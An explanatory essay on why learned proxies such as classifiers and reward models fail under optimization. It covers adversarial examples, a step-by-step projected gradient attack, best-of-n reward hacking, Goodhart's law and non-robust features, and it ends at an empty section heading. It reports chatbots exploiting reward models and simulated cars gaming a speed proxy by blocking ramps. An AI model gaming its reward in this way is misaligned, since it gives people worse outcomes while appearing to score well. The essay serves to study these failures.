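# Why a learned proxy that generalizes well on average can still fail under optimization

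## Average error, worst-case error and learned proxies

A learned proxy V is a function fitted to examples to approximate a true objective U, which is something people care about but cannot write down as a rule. The proxy's error at an input x is e(x) = V(x) − U(x). Learned proxies sort photographs, filter email, predict how untested designs will perform and grade chatbot answers, and many of them are very accurate on ordinary inputs. That accuracy can disappear when an optimizer searches for the inputs that the proxy scores highest. An optimizer is any process that selects inputs in this way, such as a person, a numerical search or a training run.

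An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each category it can choose from. The true objective is the category a careful person would name. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

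A reward model does a similar job for text. The true objective is the judgment a person would reach after thinking an answer through. Engineers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and fit a neural network to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A classifier mostly handles whatever pictures arrive, but engineers build a reward model to maximize its score, so its errors on the answers it scores highest matter most.

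### What a test score measures

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard set-up for fitting such functions, which starts with a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels (the training distribution, D), a loss function that scores each mistake, and a class of candidate functions. Researchers assume that their examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example comes from D and no draw influences another. They fit V on one set of examples, the training set, and count its mistakes on a second set not used in the fitting. The test error is the share of examples in the second set that V gets wrong. The generalization gap is the test error minus the same share for the training set, and it is large when V has merely memorized its examples.

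A low test error is strong evidence that error will also be low on further draws from D. If a classifier errs on 500 of 10,000 test pictures, its error rate over all of D is 5%, give or take about half a percentage point. This estimate doesn't require knowing how the classifier works, which is a large part of the appeal of testing this way.

But the inference holds only for D. Suppose some set of inputs turns up once in a million draws and V is wrong on every one of them. A test of 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including one, and the whole set adds only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point to the error rate. Inputs that are rare under D can still be numerous. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images of CIFAR size, a number with some 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like static and have practically no chance of turning up in a collection of photographs. Similarly,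 a reward model may agree with people on almost every pair of answers a chatbot ordinarily writes and still give absurd grades to a kind of answer the chatbot almost never writes.

### Three kinds of error

Studying how a proxy behaves near a natural input requires a measure of distance. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any single number. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An 8-bit image file stores each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in an image change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. To a person, the two images usually look the same. If every number changes by the full eight steps, the L2 distance is 1.74. Researchers using L2 on these images commonly set the limit at 0.5, which is a little over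 two steps per number if spread evenly. By comparison, the L2 distance between two images of random noise is about 23.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines classification error as the probability that an input x drawn from D receives the wrong label. It defines robust classification error as the probability that at least one point in B(x), the set of points that permitted changes to x can reach, receives the wrong label. Robust error therefore counts mistakes near x that classification error can miss. An optimizer that is not restricted to B(x) searches all inputs for x*, the one with the highest score.

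A toy case in three lines separates the quantities completely:

- The inputs are all the numbers from 0 to 100, and D picks one of the whole numbers, each with the same chance.
- The true objective is U(x) = 0 for every x.
- The learned proxy is V(x) = sin²(πx), which is 0 at every whole number and 1 halfway between them.

| Quantity | Formula | How the input arises | Toy case, changes up to 0.5 |
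|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case error | $\Pr_{x\sim D}[V(x)\neq U(x)]$ | a random draw from D | 0 |
| Robust error | $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\exists\,x'\in B(x): V(x')\neq U(x)]$ | a random draw, then a search close to it | 100% |
| Error at the maximizer | $V(x^*)-U(x^*)$, with $x^*=\arg\max_x V(x)$ | a search over every possible input | 1, the largest possible |

For a proxy that returns a score instead of a label, the average-case error is the average size of e(x) over D. A million test draws from the toy distribution would turn up no mistakes. If D picked an arbitrary number once in a million draws, the average-case error would rise to one in a million and the rest of the table would stay the same. Schmidt and colleagues similarly note that a real classifier can generalize well even when small changes to some inputs cause mistakes, as long as those inputs have a small total probability under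 D.

The worst-case error over a set of inputs is the largest error in that set. The error at the maximizer, the input with the highest score, cannot exceed the worst-case error over all inputs, but it can be smaller because another input may have a larger error. Robust error combines worst-case and average error by taking the worst case in a small neighbourhood around each input and averaging the results over D. It assumes that no permitted change alters the true label, which is false if the limit on changes is too large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note that anyone allowed to move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

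Real networks come close to the toy example. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When the images could be altered within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0%, because a search found a mislabelled version of every image. They also searched from random noise without that limit. For each of the ten categories, they found images that still look like noise to a person but that the network placed in the category with a probability above 90%.

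### How researchers found the problem

The earliest cases were deliberate attacks on spam filters. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field of adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. Spammers could get a message past the filter with a few edits that left it readable, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. They were optimizing against the filter's score, a proxy learned from past mail.

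The discovery in deep neural networks, functions with many layers of adjustable weights, surprised people more because the changes were invisible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change, measured in L2, that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched for a weighting that made the network return that label. This worked on every image they tried, in every network. One set of figures shows various photographs that a well-known classifier labels correctly, each beside a near-identical copy that it labels "ostrich".

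They called these inputs adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input found by search that a model gets wrong but a person judges easily. In their most telling comparison, which used handwritten digits, two networks with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54% fell to 0% accuracy under changes averaging about 6% of the pixel range. Larger random noise, at 10% of the range, left both networks with an error rate of 0% on the same images. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the networks labelled about half of them correctly. So the networks were robust to change in general, and it took a search to find the changes that fooled them. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, though far less often, so the failures were not accidents of one training run.

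Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalizes well could make such mistakes. They suggested that the inputs that cause them are extremely improbable yet lie near almost every natural image, as the rational numbers lie near every real number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, disagreed and attributed the mistakes to the networks' nearly linear response to their inputs, which is one of several competing explanations. They compared such networks to a Potemkin village because the classifiers work on naturally occurring data but fail elsewhere.

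Their paper also contains the field's best-known picture, which shows a photograph of a panda beside the same photograph with each pixel value changed by .007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the network classifies the altered panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues made the change with a single calculation, which they called the fast gradient sign method. The usual limit on such changes is now 8/255, or eight of these steps.

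### Searching for the worst input

Projected gradient ascent, the standard method in later research, repeats that calculation in small steps. It adjusts the image to raise the loss while holding the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images.

1. Start from a natural image plus a small random offset within the permitted limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how fast the loss rises as each of the 3,072 numbers rises.
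3. Move every number by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project. Any number that has strayed more than the limit ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any number outside the valid pixel range goes back to the edge of that range.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds or until the loss levels off.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the loss, y for the correct label and Π for the projection:

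$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Under an L-infinity limit, how far one pixel moves doesn't affect how far another can, so only the sign of each slope matters here. An L2 limit applies to the length of the whole change, so the search usually steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the change back to the permitted length. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats ε = 8/255 as the standard limit and uses steps of 2/255. Many papers call the procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

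Without the limit around a natural image, the same procedure looks for the input that maximizes the proxy. Salvatore and colleagues did this starting from noise. They raised the probability of a chosen category, kept the pixels in their valid range, and stopped when it reached 90%. Text can't be changed in tiny steps the way pixel brightness can, so optimizers of a reward model usually use other methods, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best.

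Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under attack, is only an upper bound on the true figure, because the search for an attack can miss. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient ascent, and 45.8% against twenty steps. For a handful of images, they also restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that more searching of the same kind would gain little, though it cannot rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

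### Training against the search

The obvious remedy is to put the search inside the training. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimize the expected loss over D. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimizes the expected loss at the worst point near each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

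Here δ is the change to the image and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. In practice, for each batch of images, the computer runs projected gradient ascent against the current weights, replaces the original images with the altered ones while keeping their labels, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. If the value of this expression came close to zero, almost no permitted change would cause a mistake, whatever method an attacker used to look for one.

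The benefit of adversarial training depends a good deal on the strength of the inner search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the permitted changes are large, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to the one-step method and show no resistance to the multi-step search.

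Their own CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest attack, while the same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Part of the shortfall was that robustness generalized poorly from training images to test images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a similar network that classified all its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. They attribute this at least partly to robustness requiring more training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so after more than a decade of work, changes that a person would barely notice still flip its answer from right to wrong on about 18 of every 100 test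 images. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

Adversarial training also protects a network only in the regions searched during training. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an ordinary digit classifier, which gave some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those mistakes. They could train a network to make no such mistakes on random noise without losing ordinary accuracy, but changing the noise by a single gradient step brought the mistakes back.

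## How optimization turns a rare error into a likely one

A proxy's score V is the true value U plus an error e, and an optimizer uses only the sum. Picking the highest-scoring input out of many therefore favours high e as readily as high U, and overestimates are overrepresented among the inputs it returns. A test set samples the errors without this bias, so it is a poor guide to how large they will be under optimization.

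Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the item, so the winner tends to overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) finds the same effect in best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a chatbot, scores them with a reward model and keeps the top one. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

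*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to work through by hand. A chatbot gives answer A 49% of the time, answer B 49% of the time and answer C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on a spurious feature, for which the three answers earn 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy scores come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. Yet over the chatbot's ordinary answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives:

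| n | Chance that C wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

Mild selection helps because it mostly replaces B with A. After n = 4 the growing share of C outweighs that gain, and from n = 19 on the winner is worse on average than a randomly chosen answer. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the average true value under best-of-n can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking.

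### A flaw with probability one in a million

Suppose that V is exactly right everywhere except in one flawed region, where it is too high by 1. A draw from D lands in this region with probability p, which is one in a million, and the scores there are higher than anywhere else. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns any particular output. Take the probability that one draw scores no higher than that output, raise it to the power n, and subtract the same quantity computed for draws that score strictly lower. For a region at the very top, the first term is 1 and the second is (1 − p)^n:

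$$\Pr(\text{the best of } n \text{ is flawed}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

In other words, the search avoids the flaw only if all n draws miss it.

| n | Chance that the winner is flawed | Compared with one random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | the same |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 times |
| 1 million | 63% | about 632,000 times |
| 10 million | 99.995% | about a million times |

The calculation depends on the flawed region having the highest scores. If one correctly scored output in a thousand scores higher than the flawed region, the chance of a flawed winner peaks at about 0.04%, near n = 1,000. By n = 10,000 it is lower than for a single random draw, because the candidates almost always include one of those higher-scoring outputs. Underestimates instead make the search miss good outputs. The dangerous errors are overestimates large enough to exceed the best correct scores, and a proxy can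 fail even if it has very few of them.

Best-of-n is also a weak kind of search, because it can return only what the chatbot would have written anyway. A gradient-based search uses the slope of the score to decide where to look next, and may need far fewer steps. Twenty steps were enough to nearly halve the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened image classifier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a gradient-guided search for sequences of tokens (words and pieces of words) that a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, against 0.33 for the chatbot Llama 2-chat. The gain is modest, but the reported log-probability implies that Llama 2-chat would write that sequence about once in 10^582 attempts, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it.

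### What the test error still guarantees

A short calculation gives a limit on the damage. Write Q for the probability distribution of the optimizer's outputs. The density ratio Q(x)/D(x) is how many times more likely an input is under Q than under D. The average size of the error among the optimizer's outputs is then:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q|e|=\sum_x Q(x)\,|e(x)|=\sum_x D(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\,|e(x)|\;\le\;\max_x\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_D|e|$$

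The second step multiplies and divides by D(x). *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes this reweighting as the typical way to correct a model for a change in the inputs it receives. The last step replaces every density ratio with the largest one. This gives a change-of-measure bound, in which the error under optimization is at most the largest ratio times the average error that a test estimates.

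For best-of-n, the largest ratio is at most n, because an output can win only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance on a single draw. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same figure using a family of divergence bounds whose limit is log n, the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the one-in-a-million example, the average error is 0.000001, so the bound at n = 1,000 is 0.001, almost exactly the true value. At n = 1 million, the bound is 1 and the true value is 0.63.

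Real reward models are much less accurate than that, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of candidates grows. If the average error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1 for the best of 10 answers and 1, the largest possible error, for the best of 100. The bound also assumes that the candidates come from the same distribution as the test examples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of the best available answers, and finds that this bound shrinks only as the two-thirds power of the reward model's typical error. Reducing that error by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 100.

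A finer bound takes account of how often large density ratios occur. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between V and U over ordinary behaviour, and measure the optimizer's departure from that behaviour by the χ² divergence, which is the average of Q(x)/D(x) − 1 over the optimizer's outputs. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average true value and average score that the optimizer brings about, each in units of its ordinary standard deviation. Then:

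$$\Delta U \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta V-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

For a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 whose scores are spread evenly over their range, the bound guarantees that the highest-scoring of 4 answers improves on a random one by at least 0.6 standard deviations of true value. The guaranteed improvement falls to 0.4 for the highest-scoring of 16 and disappears for 32. The score keeps rising with the number of answers, but the penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour rises faster.

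Both bounds fail completely when the search reaches inputs that D never produces, because the density ratio there is infinite. This is why the toy proxy sin²(πx) could have zero test error and still have the largest possible error at its maximizer. Laidlaw and colleagues give a more realistic case in a traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy, written by hand rather than learned, is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still, and the true score was about 25 times worse than under ordinary driving. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so records of their driving would not reveal this failure.

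*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same drift in chatbots, whose answers move under strong optimization into regions where the reward model had little training data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theorems on when maximizing a proxy must end in disaster.

### Why the tail of the error matters

A change-of-measure bound assumes the worst, namely that all the proxy's error sits exactly where the optimizer goes. If the errors are scattered differently, selection can remain useful long after the guarantee has run out. The simplest case is one where U and e are independent, both have a mean of zero, and both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with variances σ_U² and σ_e². The average true value among inputs with score v is then:

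$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid V=v]=v\cdot\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) interpret the formula as dividing optimization effort between true value and noise in proportion to their variances. If the error's standard deviation is half that of U, then 80% of any increase in the score is an increase in true value. Measured in standard deviations of U, the best of 1,000 draws has a score of about 3.6 and a true value of 2.9, and the best of a million has a score of 5.4 and a true value of 4.3. Harder selection therefore still increases true value at a million draws, even though the change-of-measure bound gives no useful guarantee there.

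*Embedded Agency* calls this mild effect regressional Goodhart and gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It is the easiest form to deal with, because anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score accordingly. The self-driving cars are an example of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes beyond the range where proxy and goal are correlated.

Even with independent errors, the Gaussian result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, a proxy might be exactly right on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and too high by at least 1 on the rest, where the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³. If the true value U is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this proxy does very well in testing, with an average error of 0.0015 and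 a correlation of 0.9985 with U. The table shows the average true value among inputs whose score passes a threshold, for this proxy and for one with Gaussian errors of equal variance.

| Threshold on V | Share of inputs that pass | Average U, heavy-tailed error | Average U, Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 690 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 17,000 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
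| 10 | 1 in 940,000 | 0.3 | 10.1 |

The two proxies are practically indistinguishable until selection keeps only about one input in a thousand. Under stronger selection, the proxy with heavy-tailed errors loses almost everything it had gained.

The reason is that one way of getting a high score can be much more probable than another. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the intuition behind these results, notes that a Gaussian value four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being five above. So when U and e are both Gaussian, a very high sum most likely comes from a moderate amount of each. In the table, by contrast, an error that exceeds 50 has a one-in-eight chance of exceeding 100, while a U of 50 practically never occurs. Nearly every input with an enormous score therefore has an enormous error and an ordinary U.

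Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose e is independent of U, is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), and has a tail heavier than U's by more than a linear factor. Then, as t grows, the average U among inputs with V above t returns to its average without selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, and U has no upper limit, the average U grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the error's tail is critical. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful.

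### When errors go with low quality

If the error is independent of U, selecting for high V can't lower the average U. A higher U makes it easier to pass the threshold, so the inputs that pass tend to have a higher U, if only slightly. In the example with three answers, best-of-100 did worse than a random answer, which was possible because the worst answer had the largest overestimate.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For a Gaussian goal and a Gaussian error with covariance c, they find that the average U among inputs with V above a high threshold m is approximately

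$$\frac{\sigma_U^2+c}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_e^2+2c}\;m$$

This grows with m whenever the goal has a larger variance than the error, whatever the covariance. The result is much worse in the heavy-tailed example, where large errors occur mainly where the goal, U, is small. U is never negative and averages 1 across all inputs, but with one choice of parameters it averages about 0.0001 among inputs scoring above 100 on the proxy, so selecting for the proxy comes close to minimizing the goal.

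Optimization can also fail when the proxy's error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of the true value U. Its error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 where U is between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Very high scores come almost entirely from inputs in the middle range, so the average U among inputs scoring above a threshold never exceeds 1, however high the threshold.

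For learned proxies, dependence between error and true value seems a more likely cause of failure than heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were approximately Gaussian, which suggests light-tailed errors. If light-tailed errors were also independent of true value, harder optimization would always help, but Gao and colleagues had measured true value falling under heavy optimization of a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the discrepancy, though they allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the optimized answers leaving the reward model's training distribution. They give the example of a model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps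 rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answer.

A review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects more broadly to treating the error as independent noise. The reviewer argues that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world where inanimate copies of humans far outnumber actual humans. This seems to describe most of the failures above correctly, and it limits what we can conclude from the tail theorems. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the tail results are proofs for specific families of distributions.

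### When average accuracy is enough

Low average error leads to safe optimization if a further condition also holds. The most reliable such condition is a uniform bound, meaning that the error is never larger than ε at any input the optimizer can reach. The input it chooses is then at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because V's score is at most ε too high for the chosen input and at most ε too low for the best one, and the chosen input scores at least as high as the best one. Random testing can't establish such a bound. Laidlaw and colleagues also find that in many realistic cases the gap between proxy and goal can be arbitrarily large, as it was for the cars waiting on the ramp.

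A bounded density ratio is easier to arrange because it depends on the optimizer, not the proxy. If no output is more than k times as likely as it is under D, the average error is at most k times the test estimate. Best-of-n has such a limit built in, as do quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary outputs. A limit on the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the optimizer's outputs, isn't enough. With the heavy-tailed proxy in the table above, an optimizer could raise the probability of an error over 1,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. The average score would go up by about 1.5, but U wouldn't improve. The density ratio for those inputs would be a billion, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that an optimizer can always raise the score this way when the scores under the original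 model are heavy-tailed.

Light-tailed error is enough to avoid failure under optimization if it is also independent of U, but a typical test doesn't include events rare enough to check either property. A sample of 16,000 inputs from the heavy-tailed proxy would include about 16 errors, probably none of them above 4, and the scores would look Gaussian. Searching directly for high scores reveals more about the tail than sampling does, but Kwa and colleagues note that their search covered only a small part of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences.

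## Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training leaves errors close to ordinary inputs because networks learn non-robust features. These are faint patterns in ordinary images that predict the label, but a small deliberate change can reverse the connection. Networks learn them because they improve accuracy on new images as well as training images, and adversarial examples exploit them. On this account, the errors don't come only from overfitting, in which a network learns accidental quirks of its training examples, so more data or better training wouldn't necessarily remove them.

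### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, for example a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over D. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho$$

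Now let an adversary change each input x by any δ in a permitted set Δ(x). The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

Here inf is the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ well above zero, but the left side of the second condition is negative. This means an adversary can make the feature point to the wrong label on average.

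A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose an image has a label y, either +1 or -1, and each of its 3,072 numbers equals 0.05y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single number matches the label 52% of the time. The sign of the sum of all the numbers matches it 99.7% of the time, because the noise largely cancels. An adversary who shifts every number by 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, towards the wrong label reduces the sum's accuracy to 0.3%.

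Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the general formula for features of this kind, which weight the numbers in an image by a list a and add them up:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, and under an L-infinity limit the numerator is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example, the usefulness is 0.94 and the penalty is 1.88, so the robust usefulness is −0.94. Goh built such a feature from real photographs of trucks and frogs by combining many individually fragile directions.

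Ordinary training doesn't discourage fragile features, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss. It doesn't favor a tail or an ear over an equally predictive texture that people can't see. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a version of this for a two-layer network on artificial data, where each input contains sparse robust features and dense non-robust features. Gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones and suppresses the non-robust ones.

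The definition is too broad. Goh shows that blending a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although nothing fragile in it predicts the label. Replying for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this but argue that their experiments rule out such blends. The case for non-robust features therefore rests mostly on two experiments.

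### Training on robust features alone

The first experiment tests whether ordinary training produces a robust network once non-robust features are removed from the data. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier that had undergone adversarial training and looked at its last internal layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. For each training image x, they started from another training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps so that the classifier produced nearly the same list for it as for x. They gave the result x's label. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so any pattern left over from it should not help predict it.

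They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set of images with an ordinary classifier as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, first unaltered and then under attack within two L2 limits.

| How they trained the network | Unaltered images | Attack, limit 0.25 | Attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
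| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered by a robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered by an ordinary classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third network never saw an adversarial example during training, yet it resisted about half of the weaker attacks. So neither ordinary training nor a particular network design produces a fragile classifier regardless of the data. But this result doesn't show that the filtered images contain only robust features. The network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and it did worse in later tests with stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured accuracy under attack at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6%,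 and ordinary training on the filtered images gave 2.0%. They conclude that the filtered images still contain non-robust features.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment bears more directly on overfitting:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a wrong target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every dog becomes a frog and every cat becomes a deer.
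3. Use projected gradient steps to change the image, within an L2 limit of 0.5, until the classifier puts it in the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, then test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled. With next-class labels, a network that learned from the visible content would get new pictures wrong, calling a dog a frog, for example. Yet the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It gave the next class in the list, which is the answer it would have learned from the visible content, for only 16.2%. With random target classes, it classified 63.3% correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine classes, accuracy was 64.4% with next-class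 labels and 87.9% with random target classes.

These results are hard to explain by overfitting alone. If the changes in step 3 exploited only accidents of the first network's training, the pattern added to a dog to make it a "frog" would have no connection with real frogs, and a second network that learned the pattern would gain nothing from it on new photographs. The second network gained a lot, so the pattern must occur in ordinary frog pictures and must help to identify them. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the new networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, and got 44% with next-class labels, so the result isn't an artefact of researchers reusing one test set for years.

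In a control, an adversarially trained network generated the changes, and the effect disappeared. The new network trained on the changed images predicted the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time, as expected if it had learned from the visible content.

The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

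Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objects that the experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it also generalized to the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues reply that both cases work for the same reason. A mediocre model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A second model trained on that mistake learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. This reply seems fair, since a model can learn something useful from another's mistakes only if the pattern behind them is predictive.

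### Leaked features and plain bugs

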